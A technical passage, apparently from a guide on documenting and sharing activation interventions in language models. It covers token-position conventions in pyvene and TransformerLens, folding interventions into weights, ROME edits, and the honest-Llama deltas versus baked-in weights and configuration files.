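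The description of the site should also include the number of layers changed together. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP activations in groups of 3, 5 and 10 adjacent layers. For each group size, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. A claim that a fact is stored "around layer 16" is hard to interpret without the group size.

Changing the metric can reverse a finding even when the intervention stays the same. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of restoring activations at the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens. With noise, this ratio was 1.74 when they measured the probability of the correct answer and 0.77 when they measured the difference between the scores of the correct and wrong answers, so the two metrics disagree about whether the last token is more important than the middle ones. With swapped subjects,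 the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. Head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 pushes the model away from "Mary". Restoring it should lower the probability of "Mary", but that probability already averaged only 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, so on average it could fall by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a negative effect as a detection only if it was below −0.027. The head scored −0.022, so they missed it using probability but detected it using the score difference, which can fall below zero.

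The score also depends on whether preferences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the base model prefers the correct answer by 4 points on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit alone prefers it by 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The discoverers of the "Mary" circuit averaged first, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* finds substantially higher scores with the other order. It also finds individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a specification should include the prompts themselves, not just their number.

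### Counting tokens in the GPT-2 example

Even short, working code can leave the intervention site unclear. The pyvene example zeroes dimensions 10 to 12 of GPT-2's layer 0 MLP output at position 3 of "The capital of Spain is". Wu and colleagues call the position the "3rd token" and the dimensions the "10th, 11th, and 12th". Because the indices start at zero, they are the 4th token and the 11th, 12th, and 13th dimensions.

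| | Start token | The | capital | of | Spain | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index without a start token | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Index with a start token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

*Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024) shows how to check which token a position index refers to. It zeroes the whole MLP output at position 3 with pyvene, does the same at index 3 with ordinary PyTorch code, and confirms that the outputs match. PyTorch counts from zero, so position 3 is the fourth token, "Spain", although the tutorial's text calls it the third. For dimensions, the tutorial explains that a block from 0 up to but not including 128 contains entries 0 to 127, so dimensions 10 to 12 are the 11th to 13th.

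The paper also numbers tokens inconsistently. In a later example, Wu and colleagues correctly describe index 3 as the fourth token. They call the word "language", at index 1, the second token in one example and the first in the next.

Someone who took the original description literally would change the 10th to 12th entries at the word "of". Two of the three dimensions would be right, but the word would be wrong. The code would run normally because all those positions exist.

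A different tool can shift the position again. TransformerLens, another widely used interpretability library, puts a special start token before the text by default. *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a listing of the library's code, explains that it does this even for models trained without such a token, because attention heads tend to use position 0 as a resting state. The listing adds that "off-by-one position errors usually trace back here". With the start token, index 3 is "of" and "Spain" moves to index 4.

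Changing the index to 4 puts the intervention back on "Spain" but does not restore the original intervened model. GPT-2 adds a different vector to each token depending on its position, and the start token has moved every word one position later. The attention heads can also attend to the start token. The specification should therefore record both the index and whether the input had a start token. Padding, which lengthens shorter prompts so that a program can process several together, also shifts the words if the software adds it on the left.

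### Fixed indices and roles

A fixed index describes the intervention on only one prompt. In "The capital of the Netherlands is", index 3 is "the", and the country has moved to index 4. A colleague who wants to extend the experiment to other countries needs a rule such as "the last token of the country's name". Zhang and Nanda also define positions by role when they restore activations at the last token of the subject, regardless of the subject's length.

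Yavuz specified the position by a role that every prompt has, the last token, so he could test the same neurons on rewordings of a question without working out new positions. Subsets of neurons that had large effects on the original wording also had large effects on the rewordings, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 (1 would mean an identical ranking).

Roles make an intervention easier to extend, but they require judgement. "The country's name" has no clear meaning in a prompt that mentions two countries, and if a name takes up three tokens, someone has to choose among them. Even when the roles are clear, a team has to choose which ones to use. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the heads that copy "Mary" into the answer when they corrupted the second "John". When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three heads with almost every variant of the method.

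A specification should ideally record both the rule for choosing the token position and the resulting indices for the original prompts. The rule lets others apply the intervention to new prompts, and the indices let them check that they have understood the rule. In the GPT-2 example, the rule is to use the last token of the country's name, and the index is 3 when the prompt has no start token.

### The remaining fields

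The record should give the model's repository name on the model hub and the commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the files. Wu and colleagues load GPT-2 through a helper function without naming a revision. The model's vectors have 768 entries, so it is the smallest GPT-2. If a team used a copy of the weights, the record should name the copy's repository. Yavuz, for example, took the Llama and Gemma weights from public mirrors rather than from the developers' own pages.

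The input is plain text with no template, but the spaces matter. The token for "Spain" in this sentence includes the space before it, and "Spain" without the space is tokenized differently. The specification also needs to identify whether dimensions 10 to 12 are neurons or outputs of the MLP, because GPT-2's MLP has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, and those indices are valid for both. Zeroing three neurons would slightly change all 768 outputs instead of zeroing only three.

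The operation is replacement, and the source value is zero. In the code, the source is a vector of 768 zeros, but pyvene uses only the three entries the user selects. Without that selection, it would replace the whole MLP output. If the source were an activation from "The capital of Italy is", the record would also need that prompt and the position to read from, because a saved pyvene configuration does not include prompts.

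The example involves no learned component and no multiplier, and the record should list both as absent, because a blank entry could also mean that someone forgot it. Even a reported multiplier can lead to errors. In the story example, Wu and colleagues scale the vector for "happy" by 0.3 before adding it. If they shared the scaled vector and also reported a strength of 0.3, a colleague might scale it again and add only 0.09 times the original vector.

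The code runs the model once on the prompt and generates no text. If it did generate text, the record would have to state whether the intervention continues as new tokens are produced. Software usually processes the whole prompt in one pass, then each new token in its own pass, reusing stored results for the earlier tokens. An intervention on "Spain" would act only during the first pass but would still affect later tokens through the stored results. A hook that always accessed index 3 would fail on the second pass, which contains a single token at index 0.

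Numerical precision doesn't change the inserted zeros, but it affects the rest of the calculation. Yavuz had to repeat his capital-city experiment in 32-bit precision (float32) because the 16-bit format bfloat16 was too coarse to measure the effects of single neurons. His two-step experiment stayed in bfloat16. When he repeated some of its interventions with a different batch size (the number of inputs processed together), the results differed by up to 0.125 to 0.5 points, depending on the model.

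Software versions can change what "dimension 10" contains. Before version 3, TransformerLens rewrote a model's weights by default on loading, so that each component's output had an average of zero. Version 3 keeps the published weights unless the user asks for the old behaviour. The rewriting doesn't change the base model's predictions, because GPT-2 already subtracts the average from the residual stream before each component uses it. But it affects interventions on individual dimensions.

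For example, take an MLP output of (2, −1, 0, 3), whose average is 1. The older version would store it as (1, −2, −1, 2). Setting the first entry to zero gives (0, −1, 0, 3) in the new version and (0, −2, −1, 2) in the old one. Once the averages are subtracted, the next component receives a contribution of (−0.5, −1.5, −0.5, 2.5) in the new version and (0.25, −1.75, −0.75, 2.25) in the old one. Zeroing the same entry is therefore a different intervention in each version. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, most research code written for the old loading function assumes the rewritten weights.

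Wu and colleagues chose no metric because they only wanted to demonstrate the software. A suitable one would be the next-token score of " Madrid" minus that of " Rome". Their helper function returns the model's final vectors rather than these scores, so the evaluation code must multiply the last vector by GPT-2's table of token embeddings. With that metric, the record below is complete except for the commit hash and version numbers, which the researcher copies from her own installation.

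| Field | Entry for the GPT-2 example |
|---|---|
| Base model and revision | `gpt2` on Hugging Face (12 layers, 768 dimensions), with the commit hash of the downloaded files |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | The tokenizer from the same revision; no template, start token or padding |
| Layer and component | Layer 0 (the first), MLP output, before the model adds it to the residual stream |
| Token positions | Index 3, counting from 0, which is " Spain"; by role, the last token of the country's name |
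| Dimensions | Indices 10, 11 and 12, counting from 0 (the 11th to 13th entries) |
| Operation | Replacement, g(h, s) = s, in these three dimensions only |
| Source values | 0, 0, 0 |
| Learned components | None |
| Strength | Not applicable |
| Prompt or generated tokens | Prompt only, in a single pass with no generation |
| Numerical precision | float32 |
| Software versions | pyvene, PyTorch and Transformers, each with its version number; weights as published, with no rewriting on loading |
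| Evaluation data and metric | "The capital of Spain is"; score of " Madrid" minus score of " Rome" at index 4, with and without the intervention |

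## Full modified weights or a small file of differences

A team with a complete specification still has to choose between uploading baked-in weights and a delta. Baked-in weights are a full copy of the model that already includes the intervention, so people can run them like any other model. A delta is a file that holds only the difference from the base model, such as a single vector, which recipients apply to their own copy of the base. The full copy can be nearly 100,000 times the size of the delta. The team can't always choose, because many activation interventions have no equivalent set of weights.

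### Folding an activation intervention into the weights

Attention and MLP outputs come from linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, the bias, which gives y = Wx + b. If an intervention adds a constant vector c to y at every token position, the output becomes Wx + (b + c). A researcher can therefore add c to the bias once, remove the hook and save the model in the ordinary way. If the layer has no bias, c becomes its bias.

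A researcher can remove a direction from a layer's output by changing the layer's weight matrix W. For a layer without a bias, the output for an input x is y = Wx. The part of y that lies along a unit vector v is vvᵀy, and subtracting it leaves (I − vvᵀ)y = (I − vvᵀ)Wx, where I is the identity matrix. The researcher computes (I − vvᵀ)W once and stores it in place of W.

In the MLP from the first section, the two neurons have activations of 1 and 2. With one column per neuron, W has the columns (0, 1, 2, 1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), so the output is (2, −1, 0, 3). Let v be (½, ½, ½, ½). The first column has a component of 2 along v, and removing it leaves (−1, 0, 1, 0). The second has no component along v, so it stays the same. The new matrix gives 1 × (−1, 0, 1, 0) + 2 × (1, −1, −1, 1) = (1, −2, −1, 2), the same result as a hook that removes v from the original output. Older versions of TransformerLens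 perform this fold when they load GPT-2. They subtract a vector's average from all its entries, which is the same as removing this direction.

Both cases follow the same rule. If the intervention has the form g(y) = Ay + c, with the same A and c for every input and position, the new matrix is AW and the new bias is Ab + c.

| Intervention, at every position | New matrix | New bias |
|---|---|---|
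| Add αs | W | b + αs |
| Zero ablation of the whole output | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation with a single mean m | 0 | m |
| Set some entries to zero | W with those rows set to zero | b with those entries set to zero |
| Remove the direction v | (I − vvᵀ)W | (I − vvᵀ)b |
| Set a subspace to a fixed source value s | (I − RRᵀ)W | (I − RRᵀ)b + RRᵀs |

The model that Suau and colleagues steered towards birds also fits this rule, because they held each of 60 neurons at a constant value. They could have shared it as full GPT-2 large weights or as a list of those neurons and their values.

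Interventions on the residual stream take more care, because the stream is a running total that no single matrix produces. Adding a vector after layer 10 is still easy, since the researcher can add it to the bias of that layer's MLP output. To remove a direction from the stream throughout the model, she has to remove it from every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, including the token embedding table. Removing it after layer 10 alone has no exact fold of this kind. She can't remove it from the matrices that write to the stream up to that point, because the layers up to 10 still use it. Changing the matrices that read from the stream later doesn't work either, because the model rescales the stream by its overall size before each reading, and that size still includes the unwanted direction.

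### Interventions with no equivalent weights

An interchange usually takes a new source value for each pair of prompts. When the prompt is "The capital of Spain is", a source value from the Italy prompt might lead to "Rome" and one from a France prompt to "Paris". A single set of weights receives only the Spain prompt and always gives the same scores for it, so it cannot match both. If the source prompt is fixed and the replacement applies at every position, s is a constant and the last row of the table covers it. The resulting model is only one of the many intervened models that an interchange experiment compares.

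Causal tracing has the same problem, because the activation it restores comes from an undamaged run of the same prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The Space Needle is in downtown". The restored value comes from the model's processing of "Space Needle", so a prompt about another building needs a different value.

An intervention that applies only at certain positions is hard to fold into the weights, even when its value is constant. A linear layer uses the same W and b for every token, so two tokens with the same x get the same y, and no change to W and b can affect only one of them. The GPT-2 example from the last section sets three dimensions to zero only at "Spain". The folded version would set them to zero at every word, which is a different intervened model. GPT-2 allows a narrow exception because it adds a separate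 vector for each position at the start. Adding c to the embedding at index 3 is the same as adding c to the row for index 3 in the position table. But this works only for a fixed index, and the index of "the last token of the country's name" varies between prompts.

Conditional and nonlinear interventions also can't be folded exactly into the weights. Steering that switches on only when a probe detects a dangerous request requires running the probe on each input, and resample ablation requires a new draw for each run. A team can still package such interventions as a complete model by adding custom code to carry them out.

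### A weight edit as two vectors

Some weight interventions are small enough to share as deltas. ROME, the fact-editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper, changes one matrix in one layer. They treat the MLP's second matrix as a memory in which a vector of neuron activations, the key, retrieves an output. Let k be the key for a subject such as Pierre Curie, and t the output that would make the model state the new fact. ROME replaces W with

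W + uaᵀ, where a = C⁻¹k and u = (t − Wk) / (aᵀk).

The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text and is used to limit damage to other memories. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + u(aᵀk) = Wk + (t − Wk) = t, as intended.

In the small MLP, k is (1, 2) and Wk is (2, −1, 0, 3). Suppose the edit should change this output to (0, 1, 0, 1), the vector from the Italy prompt, and let C be the identity. Then a = (1, 2), aᵀk = 5, and u = (−2, 2, 0, −2)/5 = (−0.4, 0.4, 0, −0.4). The update changes six of the eight entries in W, but u and a describe it completely.

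An update of this form is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. In GPT-2 XL, the matrix is 1,600 by 6,400 and contains 10.24 million numbers. The vector u has 1,600 entries and a has 6,400, so the delta can be stored as 8,000 numbers. In 32-bit precision, the delta takes up 32 kB, the edited matrix 41 MB and the whole model about 6 GB.

A colleague who runs the ROME code might not get the same edit. Meng and colleagues compute k as an average over 50 random texts that the model generates and that are placed before the subject's name. They estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia and find t by numerical optimisation. Different random texts give slightly different vectors, so u and a belong in the shared files even when the code is public.

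The delta also lets her reverse the edit by subtracting uaᵀ, or try it at half strength. If she has only the edited weights, she first needs the base model to find out what changed. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the update's rank-one structure may help her identify the edited layer.

Because the edit is in the weights, it can affect any prompt whose key overlaps with a. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. The edited model then wrote about his collaboration with "a fellow physician", but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, a mistake it had made before the edit. Across 7,500 test edits, the model preferred the original answer for 78.1% of related subjects before editing and 75.4% after. This side effect occurs whether the edit is shared as full weights or as the two vectors.

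### Training weights to imitate a vector

Researchers sometimes describe a steering vector as "tuned into" a model's weights, which is a different operation from folding, though it sounds similar. In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) started with vectors for honesty in Llama-2-13b-chat, a chat model from Meta. He ran the model on true and false statements with matching honest and dishonest personas, and took the average difference between the activations. Adding multiples of such a vector to the residual stream made the answers more or less honest. This kind of steering adds a constant at each token, so it could have been folded into the weights exactly, as in the table above.

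Ackerman instead trained the attention weights in layers 11 to 17 until the activations pointed more nearly in the vector's direction. The main part of the training loss was

0.5 × (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2,

where cos(h, v) is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if h and v point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. A second, smaller part rewarded the right answer token and kept the text from degenerating.

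The cosine depends on the direction of h but not on its length. With v = (½, ½, ½, ½), the activations (3, 0, 1, 4) and (30, 0, 10, 40) both have a cosine of about 0.78 and get the same loss. Training therefore doesn't determine how much of v to add, and the optimiser can also raise the cosine by shrinking other parts of h. The loss was computed at only one token position, the line break before the word "Answer", so it didn't require the same shift at other positions.

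The tuned model behaved somewhat like the steered one. On questions about common misconceptions, steering had little effect, while tuning for honesty clearly improved the answers. Ackerman also had two other language models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare answers to 41 open-ended prompts. Claude judged the tuned model more honest on 51% of them and the steered model more honest on 27%, with ties on the rest. GPT-4's results were similar, and neither difference was statistically significant. An exact fold would have produced the same answers as steering, apart from rounding, so almost every comparison would have been a tie.

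According to a summary of an earlier stage of the project, Ackerman's tuned models also showed some resistance to later steering. A vector +c folded into the bias has no such resistance, because steering by −c at the same site cancels it and restores the base model.

The trained change has no short description either. Ackerman trained two matrices in each of seven layers to imitate the vector. Each matrix in this model is 5,120 by 5,120, so the difference from the base could contain 367 million numbers, whereas seven steering vectors would contain 35,840. Researchers can keep the change small by training only an adapter, but the adapter would still hold an imitation of the vector. Researchers who make a claim about steering should share the vector, and people who receive only the tuned weights should treat them as a fine-tuned model.

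### One intervention in two forms

The two formats are easiest to compare where someone has published the same intervention in both. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues, introduced a method for making language models more truthful. It reports that some attention heads have clearly different activations for true and false statements. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a notebook that reimplements the method, explains that a researcher finds these heads by training a probe on each head and ranking the heads by the probes' accuracy. While the model writes, the intervention shifts the activations of the top K heads in the direction from false statements to true ones.

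This is an addition of constants, so it folds. Let θ be the direction for a head, σ the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α the strength. The intervention adds ασθ to the head's output. The layer then multiplies each head's output by that head's block Q of the attention output matrix and adds up the results. The added terms come to

bias = α Σ Qσθ, summed over the selected heads in the layer.

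In Llama-2-7b-chat, the bias for each layer is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

The earlier release contains complete weights. According to its Hugging Face model card, the author "baked" an intervention learned from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into Llama-2-7B. The repository, *honest_llama2_chat_7B* by likenneth, has two weight files of 9.98 GB and 3.5 GB. Together they take up 13.48 GB, the size of 6.74 billion weights at two bytes each. The repository also contains a 38.2 kB Python file that defines the model, presumably because the attention output layer in standard Llama-2 has no bias to hold the numbers the intervention adds.

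The later release, for pyvene, keeps only the bias terms. The repository by zhengxuanzenwu, *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B*, has a small configuration file and one file of about 10.1 kB for each of 14 layers. That size is consistent with storing 4,096 numbers in bfloat16, which takes 8,192 bytes and leaves about 2 kB for the file's own structure. In 32-bit precision, the numbers alone would take 16,384 bytes, more than the whole file. The 14 files total 0.14 MB, the size stated on the release's Hugging Face card, so the full weights are about 95,000 times as large.

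| | Baked-in weights | pyvene delta |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 13.48 GB | 0.14 MB |
| Also needed | Permission to run the repository's custom code | Llama-2-7b-chat (about 13.5 GB) and pyvene |
| Number format in the loading example | float16 | bfloat16 |
| Running time | Close to the base model's, by design | About 1.8 times normal generation, according to the card |
| Which layers change | Not visible from the file names | Visible from the file names |
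| Changing the strength | Find the biases and rescale them | Rescale 14 vectors |
| Leaving out a layer | Find that layer's bias and set it to zero | Leave out one vector |
| Acting on some positions only | Not possible with a bias | Possible with a hook |

A delta saves less for someone who doesn't already have the base model, because she also has to download that 13.5 GB model. The saving grows with the number of variants. Ten baked-in models would take about 135 GB, while ten deltas and one base model would take little more than the base alone. Size also matters more for larger models. According to the first release, its developer lacked a GPU big enough to bake the intervention into larger versions of Llama-2. A later Hugging Face release bakes an intervention on 48 heads into a 70-billion-parameter chat model. At two bytes per weight, such a model takes 140 GB. The 48 heads can lie in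 at most 48 layers, and each layer's bias has 8,192 numbers, so the same intervention would fit in less than 0.8 MB.

The card for the delta gives the 1.8-fold runtime without naming the hardware or the length of the texts. Most of the delay probably comes from the hooks, which run extra Python code at each of the 14 sites. The arithmetic can hardly be the cause, because the intervention adds only 14 × 4,096 = 57,344 numbers per token, while the model multiplies by billions of weights. A user who wants speed can avoid the hooks by folding the 14 vectors into biases on her own machine.

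The delta is much easier to inspect than the full weights. One of its filenames includes `model.layers[10].self_attn.o_proj.output`, which identifies the layer and the component, and a reader can print all 14 vectors. She can find the same biases in the full weights if she knows where to look, but to confirm that nothing else changed, she would have to compare billions of numbers with the base model.

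Neither release makes it easy to change the choice of heads. Each bias is the sum of the shifts for all the selected heads in its layer, after multiplication by the output matrix. A reader with the base model could try to undo that multiplication to see which heads were shifted, although rounding would make the result less exact. Otherwise she has to train the probes and rank the heads again, using the code in the project's official GitHub repository, likenneth/honest_llama. She can change the strength, for example by halving the vectors, but she won't know the resulting α because neither of the two Llama-2 cards gives the original value.

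Unlike the full weights, the delta can be applied to the wrong base model. Wu and colleagues designed pyvene to attach the saved intervention to whatever base model the user has loaded, so the person who shares the delta has to record which one is correct. The original LLaMA-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat all have layers of the same shape, so the 14 vectors fit any of them without an error. The loading example names the base model but not its revision, and it installs the newest development version of pyvene, not a fixed release.

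Folding can also destroy information. A bias is easy to remove from a layer that originally had none, but nobody can recover the original W from (I − vvᵀ)W, because many different matrices give the same product. For an intervention that removes a direction, sharing the vector v and an exact reference to the base model is therefore more useful. Full weights are a good second copy for people who only want to run the model, and for cases where the base model might become unavailable.

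### Does the small repository hold everything?

The 14 vectors in the pyvene release are enough to run one version of the intervention on Llama-2-7b-chat, once the user has the base model and the software. Reproducing the inference-time intervention paper requires much more, although the release's card states that the repository "contains everything you need" to do so.

The clearest mismatch is the base model. Li and colleagues report their main results for LLaMA-7B and for Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that other groups made by training LLaMA further. None of these is Llama-2-7b-chat, and adding that model's vectors to them would not recreate the paper's interventions, because Li and colleagues computed the directions for each model from its own activations. A later release by jujipotle, *honest_llama_7B*, is closer. It provides full weights for LLaMA-7B with the intervention built into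 the weights, and its Hugging Face card gives the settings, α = 15 and K = 48.

Even with the right base model, one set of vectors would not be enough to reproduce the published scores. Li and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation: they split the questions in half, found the directions on one half, tested them on the other, and then swapped the halves. Each published score therefore combines results from more than one intervened model, but the repository holds only one set of 14 vectors. The baked-in model's card identifies TruthfulQA as the source of the intervention but does not list the questions used. If a colleague tests either release on all of TruthfulQA, some of the questions may have been used to produce the vectors, and the score could be too high.

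The original method also acts at different token positions from a bias. At each generation step, it changes the activation of the newest token only. For a 12-token prompt, it shifts the 12th token and then each token of the answer as the model processes it. A bias shifts the first 11 tokens as well. Later tokens attend to earlier ones, so these extra shifts can affect the answer. The difference is larger if the software recomputes the whole text at each step instead of reusing stored results, because the original method then leaves the earlier tokens of the answer unshifted too.

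Li and colleagues' method and the baked-in model are therefore two different intervened models, even with identical directions and strength. SourcePulse's *honest_llama*, an automatic summary of the official repository, lists the caveat that the baked-in models may differ slightly from the original method because their activation differences are fixed in advance. How much this changes the truthfulness score is an open question. The delta is better for testing this because a researcher can add the same 14 vectors at every position, then at the newest token only, and compare the model's answers. The loading example doesn't pass any positions to pyvene, so she should set them explicitly.

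The scores depend on other models as well. Li and colleagues measured truthfulness with fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 that judged each answer. These judges ran on OpenAI's servers, and neither release could include them because OpenAI does not let users download GPT-3. Anyone without access to the original judges has to train or choose new ones, which can score the same answers differently. The 0.14 MB also leaves out the test questions, the evaluation code, the probes and the ranking of the heads.

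## Saving an intervention as a configuration or as a program

To use the 14 honesty vectors, someone needs to know which layers they belong to and whether to add them to the activations or replace the activations with them. A team that shares a delta therefore also has to share instructions for applying it. The team can write these instructions as a configuration, which is a declarative file of settings that a library turns into hooks, or as a program that carries out the steps itself. The pyvene library relies on configurations, while NNsight starts from a program.

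Wu and colleagues present pyvene as a response to libraries, including an early version of NNsight, in which an intervention exists only as code that runs with the model. They wanted interventions to be objects that researchers can save to disk and share through a model hub.

### From a dictionary to a folder

In pyvene, the GPT-2 example that zeroes three dimensions at "Spain" takes four statements:

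```
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({"layer": 0, "component": "mlp_output"})
wrapped = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)
wrapped(prompt, unit_locations={"base": 3}, subspaces=[10, 11, 12],
        source_representations=zeros)
wrapped.save("gpt2_zeroed")
```

The first statement builds the configuration from a dictionary, Python's structure for pairs of names and values. Here the dictionary contains only the layer and the component. The user can also choose a type of intervention, such as addition, but pyvene uses replacement by default.

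pyvene wraps GPT-2 and attaches getter hooks, which save activations, and setter hooks, which overwrite them. For an interchange, it runs the Italy prompt with getters and then the Spain prompt with setters. In a recurrent network, one module processes every time step, so an ordinary PyTorch hook runs at each one. pyvene's hooks track the time step and act only at the one the user chose.

The third statement runs the model, and the fourth writes a folder containing `config.json`, which holds the configuration in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Numbers that belong to an intervention go into separate files, one for each site. One such file in Wu's tutorial is named `intkey_layer.0.repr.block_output.unit.pos.nunit.1#0.bin`. Most of the name describes the site, which is the output of the whole of layer 0, taken at one token position at a time.

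With one more setting, `save` uploads the folder to Hugging Face. The recipient loads the base model and passes it to pyvene's `load` function with the repository name. pyvene then reads the configuration and attaches new hooks to the recipient's copy. According to the documentation from Stanford NLP, which maintains pyvene, both `save` and `load` leave out the base model's weights by default, which is how the package for the honest Llama-2 can be as small as 0.14 MB.

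Wu's tutorial takes that model through the whole sequence. He asked for a cure for insomnia that always works. The base model began with a definition of insomnia, and the intervened model began with "There is no single cure". After he uploaded the package and attached the downloaded copy to Llama-2, the answer began the same way as the intervened model's earlier one. One question is a weak test, but the answer would probably have begun differently if the package had been missing vectors. Before the upload, the intervened model took 2.7 seconds and the base model took 2.2 seconds. That is a smaller slowdown than the 1.8-fold runtime listed on the package's model card.

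### What the folder leaves out

Most details of the GPT-2 example are arguments in the third statement, which runs the model. They apply only to that run and are not part of the configuration.

| Part of the specification | Where the user supplies it | In the saved folder? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer and component | Configuration | Yes |
| Type of intervention | Configuration | Yes, as the name of a Python class |
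| Base model | Wrapper | No name or revision, only the length of its vectors |
| Token position | Run | No |
| Dimensions 10 to 12 | Run | No |
| Source value, here zeros | Run | No |
| Prompts | Run | No |
| Whether to intervene on generated tokens | Run | No |
| Metric | Separate code | No |

Stanford NLP's documentation lists positions, dimensions and source values as inputs to each run. The `save` function has settings for the folder, the upload and the base model's weights, but none for those inputs. Consistent with this, a configuration file that pyvene's first author published on Hugging Face contains layers, components and vector lengths, but no token positions, prompts or base model name.

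Someone who downloads the GPT-2 folder therefore knows only that she should replace something in the layer 0 MLP output of a network whose vectors have 768 dimensions. Leaving out an argument can also change the intervention without causing an error. Without a list of dimensions, pyvene replaces the whole vector, and without a position, it does so at every token. If she supplied the zeros but not the dimensions or the position, she would zero 5 × 768 = 3,840 numbers instead of 3.

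A sender can move a constant source value into the configuration, but the printed configuration won't show the value. Wu's tutorial does this with an intervention that sets the MLP outputs of GPT-2's first four layers to zero. When he prints the configuration, each layer's source value appears as "PLACEHOLDER". Averages over a thousand prompts would appear the same way, so a reader of the text can't tell zero ablation from mean ablation, even though the two had very different effects on Yavuz's capital-city neurons.

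The numbers have to be in the `.bin` files. The honest Llama-2 package includes them there because Wu attached each vector to its intervention when he created it. Someone who shares a package should open these files and check that the numbers are there. For zero ablation, it is simpler to use pyvene's `ZeroIntervention` type, because its name appears in the configuration and determines the source value.

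Positions can also go inside the intervention. Wu checked pyvene's position index against a one-line function that multiplies the MLP output by a table of ones, with zeros in the row for position 3. The function includes both the position and the value, so it describes the intervention more completely than the configuration does. But Wu promises saving and loading only for the library's supported intervention types, which don't include a user's own functions. The table also has five rows, so it fits only prompts of five tokens.

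Missing prompts matter most for interchange. Wu's tutorial includes an interchange with three of them:

1. GPT-2 processes "The language of Spain is", and pyvene reads the residual stream after layer 3 at "language".
2. pyvene writes that activation into the run on "The capital of Italy is", at "capital".
3. From this altered run, it reads the residual stream after layer 10 at "is" and writes it into the run on "The capital of Spain is", at the same word.

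The first swap is meant to turn the Italy prompt into "The language of Italy", and the second to carry the answer over to the Spain prompt. "Italian" becomes the fourth most likely next token, with a probability of 3.6%. The configuration contains two sites (the outputs of layers 3 and 10) and the word "serial", which means that pyvene applies one intervention after the other. A reader couldn't tell from the configuration that the experiment was about languages.

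Wu writes that the configuration file "tells everything about your configuration", but warns that users still need the data if their source values come from other examples. He suggests uploading the data to Hugging Face separately and mentions that a later version could link a configuration to a particular dataset. Until then, the sender has to state in the repository's description which dataset goes with the configuration.

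Researchers can also easily lose track of whether an intervention extends past the prompt during text generation. Wu and colleagues list interventions on generated tokens among pyvene's features, and their story example adds a vector at every step, but Stanford NLP's entry for the `generate` function still has a note that pyvene supports only basic interventions in the prompt. The function's `intervene_on_prompt` setting controls this choice but, like the positions, is set for each run. A sender should record its value rather than rely on the recipient to find the right default.

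### Trained parts

If an intervention contains trained parameters, pyvene saves them in the `.bin` files, so a colleague doesn't have to repeat the training. These files can be large. A package that mara589 published in the Hugging Face repository *intervenable-models* has a configuration of 554 bytes and a single parameter file of 473 MB, almost as large as the smallest GPT-2, whose 124 million weights take up 498 MB in 32-bit precision. The file's name shows that the intervention acts on 14 token positions in layer 8, but not which ones.

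pyvene can also train the base model itself. Researchers do this in interchange intervention training, where they adjust the network's weights until a particular interchange has the effect they want. The intervention then belongs to a base model that exists only on their computer. If they share the intervention alone, a colleague can attach it only to the published GPT-2, which gives a different intervened model.

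Bug report 147 in pyvene's GitHub repository, *IntervenableModel.save() doesn't save trained model parameters*, describes this kind of loss. In its example, a user trains a classifier on top of the model and wants to upload it. The `save` function left out the trained parameters, although `save_intervention` kept them.

In Stanford NLP's documentation, `save` and `save_intervention` both have a setting for including the model, which is off by default in `save` and on by default in `save_intervention`. But `save_intervention` stores only parameters, not the configuration. With default settings, a researcher who has trained the base model therefore gets the configuration only from `save` and the trained weights only from `save_intervention`. Turning the setting on in `save` should save both. She should test this by loading the package onto an untouched copy of the base model before she publishes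 it.

### Reading an old configuration

A configuration is meant to outlast the program that wrote it, and this depends on whether later versions of the library still read it in the same way. In the file by pyvene's first author, each site is a list of 12 items without labels. This is the entry for layer 0:

```
[0, "block_output", "pos", 1, 128, null, null, 0, null, null, null, null]
```

A later configuration on Hugging Face has 13 items for each site. In the newer documentation, Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.configuration_intervenable_model.IntervenableConfig*, the default entry has 14.

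The 13-item version is easy to decode because Wu's tutorial prints each field with its name. The first five are the layer, the component, the unit (here token positions), the number of units, and the dimension of a learned subspace. The eighth is a partition of the vector into ranges, such as entries 0 to 127 and 128 to 255. But the eighth item in the older list is 0, which isn't a partition.

Pyvene's developers probably inserted a new field, likely the seventh, which moved every later field along by one. The 0 would then be what is now the ninth field, a group number. The second site in the file, in layer 2, has a 0 in the same place. Wu's tutorial gives two sites the same group number when they should take their source values from the same prompt, and his example also uses layers 0 and 2. Someone who read the old list in the new order would look for a partition that was never there and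 miss that the two sites share a prompt. Labels would have made the file slightly longer but removed the need to guess what each value means.

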